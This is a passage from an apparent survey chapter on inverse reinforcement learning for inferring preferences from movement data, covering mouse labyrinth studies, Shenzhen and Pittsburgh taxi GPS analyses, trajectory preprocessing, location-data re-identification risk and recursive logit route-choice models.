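The most direct solution is to fit a separate reward function for each person, but this requires a long record of each person's choices. After ten trips, a driver who enjoys the view has a 28 per cent chance of having taken the bridge every time, in which case the estimated liking for it is infinite. Even after 100 trips, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 either way, when the true value is 2.

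A latent class model needs less data per person. It assumes that the population consists of a few groups, each with its own reward function, and that the analyst does not know who belongs to which. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, applied this idea to IRL by clustering trajectories according to the intention behind them. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

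1. Given the current reward functions, it calculates the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster.
2. It then refits each cluster's reward function, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably belong there.

The method was demonstrated on a person driving in a simple highway simulator. In the bridge example, if all of a driver's trips count as one trajectory, three crossings out of three give a probability above 99 per cent that the driver belongs to the group that enjoys the view. If the two groups' weights were +0.5 and −0.5, the probability would be only 82 per cent. The data needed per person therefore depends on how different the groups are. Each group must also contain enough people to estimate its reward function.

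The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, used a Dirichlet process prior to avoid fixing this number in advance. Under this prior, each new trajectory is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, but always has some chance of starting its own.

Economists often use random coefficients, which let tastes vary continuously. The analyst assumes that each person's weights $w$ come from a distribution $f$, such as a normal distribution, and estimates its mean $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$. The likelihood of person $i$'s choices is an average over all the weights that person might have:

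$$L_i(\mu,\Sigma)=\int\Big[\prod_t \pi(a_{it}\mid s_{it};w)\Big]f(w\mid\mu,\Sigma)\,dw$$

A few trips per person can be enough to estimate the distribution if there are many people. Each person's estimate then combines their own trips with the distribution for the population. Suppose weights on the bridge have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one driver's trips give an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1. The combined estimate for that driver is 1. If further trips halved the standard error and still gave an estimate of 2, the combined estimate would be 1.6.

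The computer usually approximates the average by trying many random values of $w$, and has to solve the soft Bellman equation for each. The assumed shape of the distribution also matters. A normal distribution fitted to the drivers in the example would place many of them near zero, where there are none, so two latent classes would describe them better.

### Goals whose weights change

Clustering whole trajectories allows a driver to have different goals on different days, but not to change goals on the way. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, let the reward vary from moment to moment. They built it from a few "goal maps", each of which gives every location a fixed reward:

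$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

Here $u_k(s)$ is the reward that map $k$ gives location $s$, and $\alpha_{k,t}$ is the weight on that map at time $t$. If a mouse's water map has a weight of 3 and its home map a weight of 1, it will tend to head for water. If the weights later swap, it will tend to go home.

Estimating a separate reward for each of 127 locations at each of 20 moments would require 2,540 numbers. With two maps, the model needs 294. It also assumes that the weights drift gradually, since thirst and tiredness usually change more slowly than a mouse makes decisions. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps and the weights. At each moment, the model calculates the mouse's policy as if the current reward would last forever, so it can't account for a mouse turning back early because it expects to get tired.

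Ashwood and colleagues first simulated 200 trajectories on a grid of 25 squares, with the weight shifting from a water map to a home map over 50 steps. The method recovered both maps and their weights accurately. But models with two and three maps predicted new trajectories equally well, and the researchers chose two partly because they knew it was the true number.

They then used recordings by Rosenberg and colleagues of mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at one end of the labyrinth. For these mice, the method found a water map and a home map. The water location was the most rewarding at the start of a visit, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. Another ten mice had not been deprived of water and had no water port. For them, the method found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave rewards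 across much of the labyrinth but not at home. In both groups, the model predicted new trajectories much better than methods with a fixed reward.

Ashwood and colleagues attribute the thirsty mice's change of goal to satiation and fatigue. A simpler explanation is that the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had little reason to stay. A fixed reward function could produce the same behaviour if the state included the time since the last drink. The method also needs more than 100 trajectories with similar timing, and the researchers selected about 200 from each group of mice. The results therefore describe typical visits by a group rather than the changing goals of any one mouse.

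### Switching between goals

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced SWIRL, a model in which an animal switches between distinct modes instead of blending goals, and each mode $z$ has its own reward function. The probability of the next mode depends on the current mode and location, $P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,s_t)$, so a mouse can become more likely to switch from seeking water to going home when it reaches the water port. The reward can also depend on where the animal has just been. Fitting the model alternates between estimating the probability of each mode at each moment and improving the reward functions and switching probabilities.

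In a simulation where the agent could get water only once per visit, SWIRL recovered the rewards accurately only when it included both the location-dependent switching and the previous location. Ke and colleagues then applied SWIRL to 238 trajectories of 500 steps each from the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, whereas earlier studies had selected similar trajectories of about 20 steps.

SWIRL found three modes, which the researchers called water, home and explore. In the explore mode, arriving at the port had a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mouse already there, leaving had a reward of 1.0 and staying 0.4, which fits the 90-second rule. SWIRL predicted new trajectories better than a model with one fixed reward, and both the location-dependent switching and the history-dependent reward contributed to the improvement.

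Looking further back improved the predictions again, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. The 127 locations give 16,129 combinations of two locations and about two million combinations of three. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) instead estimates the current goal with a small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. On the same 238 trajectories, this model with three goals gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for SWIRL and 42 per cent for the same model with one goal.

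The figure rose to 59 per cent with six goals. Sheng and colleagues still preferred three, partly because the labyrinth had two obvious destinations and exploration accounted for much of the rest. Adding goals also kept improving the fit on recordings of people operating a robot arm, but any goals beyond four corresponded to brief adjustments of the gripper. Predictive accuracy therefore does not establish how many goals an animal or a person has.

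### What experimenters can check

Researchers studying the mice knew which ones were thirsty, where the water was and how often it was available, so they could check whether the inferred goals made sense. The inferred reward at the water location was high for the thirsty mice and no higher than average for the others. But the mice that were not thirsty also had no water port, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of thirst from the effect of having water there.

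In another experiment, Markowitz and colleagues measured dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, while mice wandered around an empty arena. Ke and colleagues divided this behaviour into five modes. The correlation between inferred reward and dopamine was 0.48 and 0.40 in two modes, but only 0.04 to 0.27 in the other three. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.3 for the same experiment. These results suggest that the inferred rewards reflect something real, but a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation.

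Including the animal's previous behaviour in the reward improved SWIRL's predictions in the labyrinth but worsened them in the arena. Ke and colleagues suggest that the arena predictions may have worsened because they had merged repeated behaviours, so one step could represent very different lengths of time. Analysts face a similar problem when they reduce a phone trace to a list of places.

Human mobility records seldom allow any of these checks. A GPS trace may show that a driver stopped at a café, but not whether the driver was hungry, tired or meeting a friend. An analyst who finds a "café mode" in the data usually has no independent evidence of what it means.

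### How taxi drivers' inferred preferences changed

In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) used IRL to study how drivers in Shenzhen, China, learned where to look for passengers. They had GPS records from 17,877 taxis in 2014 and 2016. The average hourly earnings of drivers who started in March 2014 rose by up to 100 per cent over about two years, while the average for all drivers stayed fairly stable.

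The researchers divided the city into 1,158 squares and the day into five-minute intervals, giving about 330,000 states. In each state, a driver could stay put or move to one of eight neighbouring squares. The reward was a weighted sum of two kinds of features. "Profile" features described the driver's circumstances, such as the distance from home and the time left in the shift. "Habit" features included the usual number of pickups in the area, the average length of trips starting there, the traffic, and the distance to the train station and airport.

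Pan and colleagues estimated each driver's weights month by month, using a method that does not require transition probabilities, and compared the weights for July 2016 with those for each of the next five months. Among the 200 drivers whose hourly earnings rose most between July and December, the weights on pickups, trip time and traffic changed significantly, but only after more than three months. Their weights on profile features did not change significantly. Among 200 drivers with steady earnings, no weights changed significantly.

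Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis in *DHPA*. After they corrected for multiple tests, the changes for pickups and traffic remained significant, but the change for trip time did not. But they had chosen which features to retest after seeing the first results, so the correction was probably too lenient. They also added the 200 drivers whose earnings fell most. These drivers' weights changed even more, often in one direction and then back, so a change in weights was not in itself a sign of improvement.

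Of the drivers whose earnings rose most, 62 per cent gave less weight to the number of pickups in an area in December than in July. Pan and colleagues suggest that areas with many pickups are often congested, which makes trips slow. One driver, whom they call John, instead moved towards busy areas in the morning rush hour, and his earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour.

A more basic difficulty with the study is that IRL normally assumes people have already settled on a good policy. Pan and colleagues therefore selected their groups from the 3,000 highest earners each month, which makes the assumption more plausible but excludes many of the beginners who had most to learn.

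### Taste or knowledge

John may have wanted to earn more money all along and learned where to find passengers. He probably did not come to like busy streets, but the model cannot distinguish these explanations because its features describe places rather than the driver's beliefs about them.

Suppose a driver gives each expected pickup per hour a weight of 0.25, and the station has 8 more pickups per hour than a nearby square. As a beginner, he thinks it has only 2 more, so he values the station 0.5 more than the square and chooses it 62 per cent of the time. Once he learns the true number, he values the station 2 more than the square and chooses it 88 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes he always knew the true number will infer that his weight on pickups rose from 0.06 to 0.25. A fully informed driver whose weight on pickups had quadrupled in this way would make the same choices.

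This differs from a fixed false belief because the driver's behaviour eventually reflects the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study when an observer can use this to infer what a learner wants. The answer depends on how the person learns.

If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss shrinks towards zero, they can infer which action is best but not how much better it is. For example, a driver who always goes to the station might strongly prefer it or be indifferent between the station and everywhere else. The observer can predict well by assuming that the learner's last action is the best one, because the total loss from following these predictions is at most slightly more than the learner's own.

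The observer can infer more from a learner who chooses by the softmax rule and whose estimates of the rewards approach the true ones, because this person still takes worse options sometimes. For a single repeated choice, the observer can estimate the rewards from $p_t(a)$, the share of past choices in which the learner took action $a$:

$$R_t(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big]$$

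Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\beta$ is $1/\sigma$, which the observer must know. The second term sets the average reward to zero. Early mistakes distort the estimate, but their influence fades. If the taxi driver chooses the station 62 per cent of the time for 20 shifts and 88 per cent of the time afterwards, the estimated advantage of the station is 1.58 after 100 shifts and 1.95 after 1,000, approaching the true value of 2. An analyst could also discard the early shifts, as Ashwood and colleagues did with roughly the first 25 trajectories of each mouse.

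Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for the value of each action in a series of connected choices, which includes both the immediate reward and the rewards that follow. Separating the two still requires an anchor action or a similar assumption.

These guarantees assume that the true reward never changes. Under that assumption, researchers can recover a driver's taste even as the driver's knowledge changes, but they cannot use the guarantees to test whether the taste is fixed. If behaviour keeps changing long after the driver should know the city, and the city itself has not changed, this kind of learning cannot explain it. If behaviour changes once and then settles, either learning or a change in taste could explain it.

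To tell a change in preferences from a change in knowledge, an analyst needs evidence about what the driver knew. An app that shows current demand could provide this evidence because, like the road sign for the tunnel, it should change the choices only of drivers who lacked the information. Records may also help without an experiment. If John had come to care more about pickups, his choices should have changed even in neighbourhoods he already knew well, whereas if he had only learned where passengers were, they should have changed mainly in places new to him.

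## Turning location records into sequences of decisions

Phones and taxi GPS units record positions and times. The analyst has to turn these records into the states, actions and available alternatives that IRL requires. Mistakes in this step can make the estimated reward include preferences that nobody has.

### Why movement is evidence of preferences

Travel takes time and often costs money, so people seldom travel without a reason. Someone who passes one supermarket to shop at another ten minutes further on had some reason to spend the extra ten minutes. People also repeat similar trips often, so the analyst can observe many choices by the same person. A map shows many of the roads, trains and shops they could have used instead, but it doesn't show whether they owned a car.

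Researchers have also used location records to look for statistical laws of movement. *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility* (2010) introduced one of the best-known models, *exploration and preferential return*. In this model, a person who has visited $S$ places goes somewhere new with probability $\rho S^{-\gamma}$, and otherwise returns to a known place, chosen with probability equal to its share of past visits. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.22$, the probability of going somewhere new falls from 30 per cent for someone who has visited 10 places to 18 per cent for someone who has visited 100.

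The law doesn't include people's goals, so it gives an office and a park the same probability if a person has visited them equally often, and it can't be used to predict what the person would do if the park began to charge for entry. It also ignores distance when people return to known places. *Characteristics of human mobility patterns revealed by high-frequency cell-phone position data* (2019) found that such models match phone data over long periods but greatly overestimate how far people travel over short ones, partly for this reason.

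The law also fits some people much better than others. Napoli, Karsai and Moro (2024), in *One rule does not fit all*, compared it with the movements of 1.5 million phone users in 11 American metropolitan areas. The law matched the averages well, but many individuals departed from it by more than chance would explain. These people explored rarely and in bursts, and tended to return to the same routine places several times in a row. They were also more likely to live in poorer and more densely populated neighbourhoods. In Boston, neighbourhood characteristics and the kinds of places people visited accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in fit.

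Napoli and colleagues suggest that people short of time and money have less freedom to explore. A model of decisions can represent these limits only if the analyst has information about them.

### What each source records

| Source | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| GPS traces | Detailed routes, often over many days | The purpose of a trip, and any movement while the signal is missing |
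| Phone-mast records | Approximate locations of very large numbers of people | The road taken, and any movement between calls, messages and data exchanges |
| Fare cards | Public transport transactions | Trips by car, by bicycle or on foot |
| Travel diaries | Trip purposes, household members, available vehicles | Everything outside the one or two days they usually cover |
| Traffic counts | Total flow on a road | Who is travelling, and where to |

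Phone masts locate a person to within a few hundred metres in a city centre and a few kilometres in the countryside, according to Pang's *Development of an Agent Model for People Flow Simulation*. Such a record may show that a commuter crossed a river but not which bridge they used.

Combining sources can fill some of the gaps. If a traveller kept a diary and carried a GPS device, the analyst can use the two records to reconstruct the same trips. But the diaries and traces often come from different people. Tran and colleagues point out that the analyst can then use them only to learn about the population those people belong to, and should not join them as if they described one traveller.

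### From positions to trips

The first step is to find where the person stopped. Napoli and colleagues ignored stays shorter than five minutes or longer than a day, and looked for venues within 200 metres of each remaining stay. They assumed a person's home was their most common location between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

Such rules work for most people but can mislead. They may label a hospital as a night nurse's home. They also miss the stop when a parent takes only three minutes to drop a child at school. The record then shows a 28-minute drive to work by someone who could have driven there in 20, and the analyst may wrongly infer that the parent likes the street the school is on.

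The next step, map matching, assigns positions to roads. Suppose that GPS errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and that one point lies 10 metres from a highway and 30 metres from a parallel local road. The point is

$$\exp\Big(\frac{30^2-10^2}{2\times 20^2}\Big)=2.7$$

times as likely if the driver was on the highway. But if only 20 per cent of drivers there use the highway, the chance that this driver did is 40 per cent. A program that always picks the nearest road would get such cases wrong more often than not. Tran and colleagues recommend keeping every plausible route, with its probability, when the positions do not settle the matter.

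### Choosing states, actions and an end point

For a single trip, the state is usually the current road and the destination, an action is the next road, and the process ends on arrival. A whole day is harder to describe, because the person also decides where to go, when to leave and how long to stay.

Pang modelled a day's travel in Japanese cities using positions from a disaster-alert app. The model divides the day into half-hour steps and the city into squares one kilometre wide. The state consists of the person's square, the time and information about the area. An action is a choice of destination and whether to get there on foot, by vehicle or by train. Every trip has to finish within one step. If someone makes several trips in the same half-hour, a train trip takes precedence over a vehicle trip, and a vehicle trip over a walk. The features include night-time population, numbers of employees,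 road density, and the distance and duration of each trip.

Pang estimated a separate set of weights for each time step, because different places attract people at different hours. This takes more data. In tests on a travel survey of Tokyo, the weights fluctuated erratically when Pang used fewer than 500 people's days. Separate weights are also harder to interpret. A high weight on business districts at half past eight may only mean that people have to be at work by nine.

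A state made up of place and time also leaves out what the person has already done. Pang notes that a simulated traveller with no memory cannot reproduce a pattern as basic as home, work, home. Pang therefore made simulated travellers sometimes repeat their earlier actions. Tran and colleagues instead expand the state, which can include the activities completed so far and the time and money left. With 1,000 squares, 48 half-hours and three errands that are each either done or not, there are 1,000 × 48 × 2³ = 384,000 states. This larger model can represent a parent who must take a child to school before going to work.

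The length of a step matters too. Half-hour steps turn an eight-hour working day into 16 separate decisions to stay. If a worker has a 95 per cent chance of staying each time, the chance of staying all day is only 44 per cent. A semi-Markov model avoids this by including the duration in the action, so the worker chooses once to work for eight hours and the clock moves forward eight hours.

The analyst also needs to specify how the day ends. If the person must be home by midnight, the model should include that constraint. Otherwise, the last trip of almost every day will look like evidence that the person prefers residential areas.

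### Errors and gaps in the record

An observation model describes how a person's actual movements become the recorded data. Let $\tau$ be the true trajectory and $y$ the record. Their joint probability is

$$P(y,\tau)=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\times\;P(y\mid\tau)$$

The last factor is the observation model, and the other factors describe the traveller and the road network. The analyst finds the probability of a record by summing the product of all the factors over every trajectory that could have produced it.

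Without the last factor, recording errors look like inconsistent behaviour. Suppose 90 of 100 drivers take a highway and the other 10 take a bridge, but map matching assigns one trip in ten to the wrong road. The data will show 82 drivers on the highway. Under the softmax rule with $\sigma=1$, the highway's estimated advantage falls from 2.20 to 1.52. An analyst who knows the error rate can correct for it.

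Gaps can do more damage because they do not occur at random. For example, GPS signals fail in tunnels. Suppose 40 per cent of drivers use a tunnel, and their phones lose the signal on 90 per cent of those trips, compared with 5 per cent of trips by other roads. If the analyst discards every trip with a gap, only 4 tunnel trips and 57 others will remain out of 100. The tunnel's share will appear to be 7 per cent, as if drivers strongly disliked it. With an observation model that includes these failure rates, the analyst can instead keep the trips with gaps and give each a 92 per cent probability of having gone through the tunnel.

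Even when a gap carries no such clue, the roads on either side of it contain information about the route. Mai, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations*, showed how to use it without listing every path across the gap. Let $h(s)$ be the probability that a driver on road $s$ later reaches road $b$, where the signal returns. Then

$$h(b)=1,\qquad h(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,h(s')\quad\text{for every other road } s$$

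where $P(s'\mid s)$ is the probability, under the current reward weights, that the driver turns from $s$ into $s'$. This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per road, which a computer can solve even when loops make the number of possible paths infinite.

For example, a phone records a driver on High Street and then nothing until Station Road. The model predicts that 60 per cent of drivers on High Street turn into Mill Lane and 40 per cent into Park Lane. From there, 70 per cent of those on Mill Lane and 50 per cent of those on Park Lane continue to Station Road. The probability of the incomplete record is therefore

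$$0.6\times 0.7+0.4\times 0.5=0.62$$

The analyst never has to decide which lane the driver used. This probability changes with the weights, and the search for the best weights uses it along with the complete parts of the trip. Mai and colleagues also found a way to handle all the gaps on trips to the same destination with one system of equations, so more gaps hardly increase the computing time.

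They tested the method on 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, a network of 7,459 road links. They randomly deleted between 10 and 90 per cent of the links from the records, always keeping the origin and destination. They then estimated two models from the remaining links and measured how well each fitted the complete trips. The table shows the average log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero is better.

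| Links deleted | Recursive logit, gaps used | Recursive logit, gaps ignored | Nested version, gaps used | Nested version, gaps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2,646 | −2,646 | −2,162 | −2,162 |
| 10% | −2,646 | −2,646 | −2,258 | −2,362 |
| 50% | −2,647 | −2,649 | −2,528 | −2,683 |
| 90% | −2,653 | −2,679 | −2,659 | −2,684 |

Recursive logit has only four weights to estimate here, and it did well on incomplete data even when Mai and colleagues ignored the gaps. The nested version, which lets the amount of randomness vary between junctions, fitted much better on complete data but lost this advantage as links were removed, and it did worse than the simpler model with half the links missing and the gaps ignored. When Mai and colleagues accounted for the gaps, it stayed ahead until about 80 per cent of the links were missing. The links were deleted at random, so the test does not cover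 cases like the tunnel, where the analyst would also need to model why the signal failed.

### Constraints that look like tastes

The analyst also has to decide which actions were possible in each state. Suppose that suburban residents without cars can get into town only by bus, which runs on three evenings in five. Half of them go when it runs, so on average they go out on 30 per cent of evenings. An analyst who assumes that the trip is always possible will infer that they prefer staying at home by log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, although they are indifferent. The same analyst will predict that running the bus every evening would change nothing, when in fact they would go out on 50 per cent of evenings.

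A school run can have the same effect. A parent who has to be at the school gates at half past eight and again at three may spend much of the time between at home because the gap is too short for a job in town. The analyst can represent this by removing any action that would make the parent late. The model can then predict that an after-school club would free the parent to work, whereas a model in which the parent strongly prefers being at home would predict little change.

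People can break some limits at a penalty. A person may be able to arrive late for work, for example, so the penalty for lateness belongs in the reward. The state can include a fare budget or the range of an electric car, which shrinks as the person travels. Other constraints depend on longer-term choices. A household without a car cannot drive tonight, but it might buy one if the bus service closed.

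Movement records alone seldom show whether an action was impossible or just strongly disliked, because people almost never take either kind. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend using outside evidence, such as regulations or people's own statements about which options they had. Pang instead treated two squares as connected by train, for example, only if someone in the data had made that trip. This makes the computation manageable, but the model can treat an unpopular destination as unreachable. It would also predict no trips on a new railway line until the analyst added the line by hand.

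### Whose movements the data contain

Even a perfect reconstruction describes only the people whose devices produced the data. Napoli and colleagues began with 14.3 million phones and kept 1.5 million people. They dropped phones with too few recorded positions, people without a clear home, and the fifth of the remaining users who had visited the fewest different places. Dropping this last group was sensible for a study of exploration, but it would remove many of the people most relevant to a study of why people stay at home.

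How often people make calls also differs between places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that 37 per cent of mobile users in Shenzhen made calls frequently, compared with 80 per cent in the United States, so records that depend on calls would cover a much smaller share of people in Shenzhen.

Uneven coverage distorts estimates when the people missing from the data have different preferences from those in it. Suppose half of a city's drivers value their time at $10 an hour and the other half at $30, but the second group is three times as likely to appear in the data. The estimated average will be $25 instead of $20. The analyst could correct this by giving the first group more weight, but phone data rarely show who belongs to which group.

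Some researchers try to predict such traits from people's movements. Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, using travel surveys from the Seattle region for which they knew people's actual traits. The table compares their most accurate model for each trait with always guessing the most common group.

| Trait | Always guessing the most common group | Best model |
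|---|---|---|
| Age (six groups) | 31% | 53% |
| Gender | about 50% | 55% |
| Household income (five groups) | 54% | 56% |
| Number of children (none, one, two, three or more) | 69% | 81% |

Children leave the clearest traces, such as trips to school and cars with several people in them. Gender and income are hard to predict. When Uğurel and colleagues trained the models on surveys from 2017 and 2019 and tested them on the 2023 survey, the best model for income was right 59 per cent of the time, no better than always guessing the highest bracket. Phone data would probably give worse results, since they don't include the purpose of each trip or who else was travelling, which the surveys recorded.

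Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Go is Who You Are*, used IRL for the same task, with a large language model guiding the search for a reward function. They report much better predictions than earlier methods on the 2017 Seattle survey. If an inferred reward function helps reveal someone's age or income, it is itself sensitive information.

### How few points identify a person

Removing names from location data does little to hide the people in it. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) examined three months of phone records from a million people, accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. Two points, each a known place and time, were enough to single out 69 per cent of people, three were enough for 93 per cent and four for 98 per cent. Someone could learn such points from a few social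 media posts.

Larger datasets offer only limited protection. Using a statistical model, Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would still single out 93 per cent of people among 60 million. Under weaker assumptions, they could prove only that the share is at least 22 per cent, which is still well above the 5 per cent that a United Nations data centre treats as an acceptable risk.

Hiding the city and the dates does not solve the problem either. The public dataset described in *YJMob100K* covers 100,000 phone users in an undisclosed Japanese city, with locations rounded to 500-metre squares, times rounded to half-hours, and days numbered instead of dated. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) compared the density of the records with population maps of Japan's ten largest cities, trying every rotation and reflection, and found a near-perfect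 match with Nagoya. They then looked for days off work outside weekends, one of which was a Tuesday. Only one stretch of the calendar between 2015 and 2024 fitted the whole pattern, and it began on 15 September 2019. On that dating, the quietest day in residential areas was the Saturday when Typhoon Hagibis struck.

Mishra and colleagues also tested ways of adding noise or scrambling locations. Settings strong enough to protect people made the data much less useful, and settings that kept the data useful left much of the revealing structure in place. How much the lost detail matters for IRL depends on the question. A 500-metre square may contain both a highway and the local road beside it, so rounded data can still show which part of town people go to but often not which road they take.

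Some analyses do not need individual traces. When the reward is a weighted sum of features on a road map, maximum entropy IRL uses only the observed feature totals and the number of trips between each origin and destination. A phone company could calculate and share these figures without releasing the traces, as long as it merged or left out journeys that only a few people make. The analyst could then estimate average preferences, but could not follow each person's choices over time to learn how preferences differ between people.

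## What route choices reveal about preferences

Drivers often pass up the fastest route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, cite research on 2,517 trips by 102 drivers, who took the fastest route, as judged by a commercial route planner, on only 35 per cent of trips. They also asked 21 students to choose between seven routes connecting two familiar places, in situations such as rush hour and fresh snow. No route was the favourite of more than eight students in any situation, and only six students chose the same route every time. Four online map services recommended three different routes for the same trip.

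Some of this variation probably reflects drivers' preferences about things besides time, and some reflects information the route planner did not have. Studies of route choice try to infer these preferences from recorded trips, but their estimates often include the effects of the missing information.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

The first large test of IRL on routes used about three months of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who had an average of 13 years' experience. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. After matching the records to the map, Ziebart and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the trips because they were too short, too circular or too noisy. They estimated the reward from a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

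The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, which measured miles driven by road type, speed category and number of lanes, and counted turns by kind. All drivers and destinations shared one set of weights. The researchers expressed the weights in seconds, so that a mile of interstate counts as 55 seconds, the time it takes at 65 miles per hour. Each additional road segment adds 1.4 seconds, however short it is, so a route with 50 more segments than another has to be 70 seconds better in other ways to match it. This weight probably stands partly for delays at junctions, because the features did not include traffic lights or stop signs and drivers are unlikely to dislike segments themselves.

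The table compares the most likely route under each model with the route the driver took.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, judged by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice rule from Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy IRL also gave the drivers' actual routes a typical probability almost three times as high as the Bayesian rule did. Part of its improvement over the fastest-route model may come from weights that capture travel time better, since the fastest-route model estimated travel times from each road's speed category. The comparison between the two therefore does not show how much drivers care about things other than time.

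In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same group added the time of day, the day of the week, and reports of accidents, congestion and closures. They also gave each road segment its own adjustment and used 80 per cent of the trips for estimation. The share of trips matched for at least 90 per cent of their distance rose to 61.0 per cent, compared with 44.0 per cent for the fastest route. In a separate test on 55,725 turns with the destination known, adding the information about time and traffic raised the share of turns predicted correctly from 91.0 to 93.2 per cent.

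The turns are also evidence that a reward function makes better use of limited data than a table of past choices. A table that ignored the destination predicted 85.8 per cent of turns. When Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into four million possible destinations and counted turns separately for each, accuracy fell to 59.3 per cent, because few earlier trips had gone to the same place. The reward weights avoid this problem because every trip helps estimate them, wherever it ends.

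### Inferring where a driver is going

A reward function estimated from complete trips can also be used to infer the destination of an unfinished one. Suppose a driver has gone from $A$ to $B$. Let $V_d(s)$ be the value of being at $s$ when heading for destination $d$, from the soft Bellman equation with $\sigma=1$. Then

$$P(d\mid A\to B)\ \propto\ P(d)\,e^{V_d(B)-V_d(A)}$$

Here $P(d)$ is the fraction of trips from $A$ that end at $d$. The reward for the roads already driven is the same for every destination, so it cancels.

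For example, suppose that the airport and the stadium are equally common destinations and each minute of travel has a reward of −0.1. The driver's first few turns lead 7 minutes closer to the airport and 5 minutes further from the stadium. The airport is now $e^{0.7+0.5}=3.3$ times as likely as the stadium, so its probability is 77 per cent.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 taxi trips without giving the model a short list of destinations. After a tenth of the trip, its estimate of the destination was off by an average of 6.7 kilometres. The best version of an earlier system called Predestination, which assumes only that people head efficiently towards their destination, was off by 7.7 kilometres. By 60 per cent of the way, the advantage had disappeared, with errors of 4.7 kilometres for their model and 4.5 for Predestination. Knowing which roads drivers prefer therefore helped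 most early in the trip, when the model had seen little of the route. Taxi drivers' destinations are also harder to predict than most people's, because they visit many more places.

### Recursive logit on a road network

Transport researchers had long estimated similar weights by listing some candidate routes for each trip and modelling the choice between them. But nobody knows which routes a driver considered, and adding or removing candidates can change the estimates considerably. Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013) removed the need for a list by introducing recursive logit in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*. They showed that choosing one link at a time is equivalent to a single choice among infinitely many routes, including those with loops.

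Recursive logit is quick to estimate because the soft Bellman equation becomes linear when the randomness is the same everywhere and there is no discounting. Writing $z_k$ for $e^{V(k)/\sigma}$ gives

$$z_k=\sum_a e^{r(k,a)/\sigma}\,z_a,\qquad z_{\text{destination}}=1$$

where the sum covers the links $a$ that a driver can take from link $k$. In the commuter network, each street from the junction has a reward of −0.8, so $z$ is $2e^{-0.8}=0.90$ at the junction. At home it is $e^{-1.2}\times 0.90+e^{-2.0}=0.41$, and its logarithm is −0.90, the value of home calculated earlier. On a real network with loops, the computer solves all the equations for a destination together.

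*A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) describes the Borlänge car trips that both studies used. The trips went to 466 destinations and included more than 37,000 link choices. The town had little congestion, so the researchers could treat travel times as fixed. The reward depended on travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant for each link. The constant penalises routes with many crossings.

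Each coefficient shows how one more unit of a feature changes a route's odds. Suppose a minute has a coefficient of −2.5 and a left turn one of −1, with $\sigma=1$. If two routes differ only in that one has an extra left turn, that route is $e^{-1}\approx0.37$ times as likely to be chosen. The ratio of the coefficients implies that drivers would accept 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, of extra travel to avoid a left turn. If the travel times leave out the wait before turning left, some or all of those 24 seconds may be the wait itself. The Borlänge model also contained no tolls or other monetary costs, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of time in money.

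### Overlapping routes

Basic recursive logit treats two routes that share most of their length as separate options. To correct for this, Fosgerau and colleagues added a feature called link size, which estimates how much of the traffic between two places would use each link. The model can then make heavily shared links less attractive, so that it does not assign too many drivers to a group of similar routes. The analyst has to compute link size in advance from assumed weights, and recompute it whenever the network changes. If it is not recomputed after a road closes, the model raises the probabilities of all the remaining routes by the same proportion, even though drivers who lose one route are likely to switch to a similar one.

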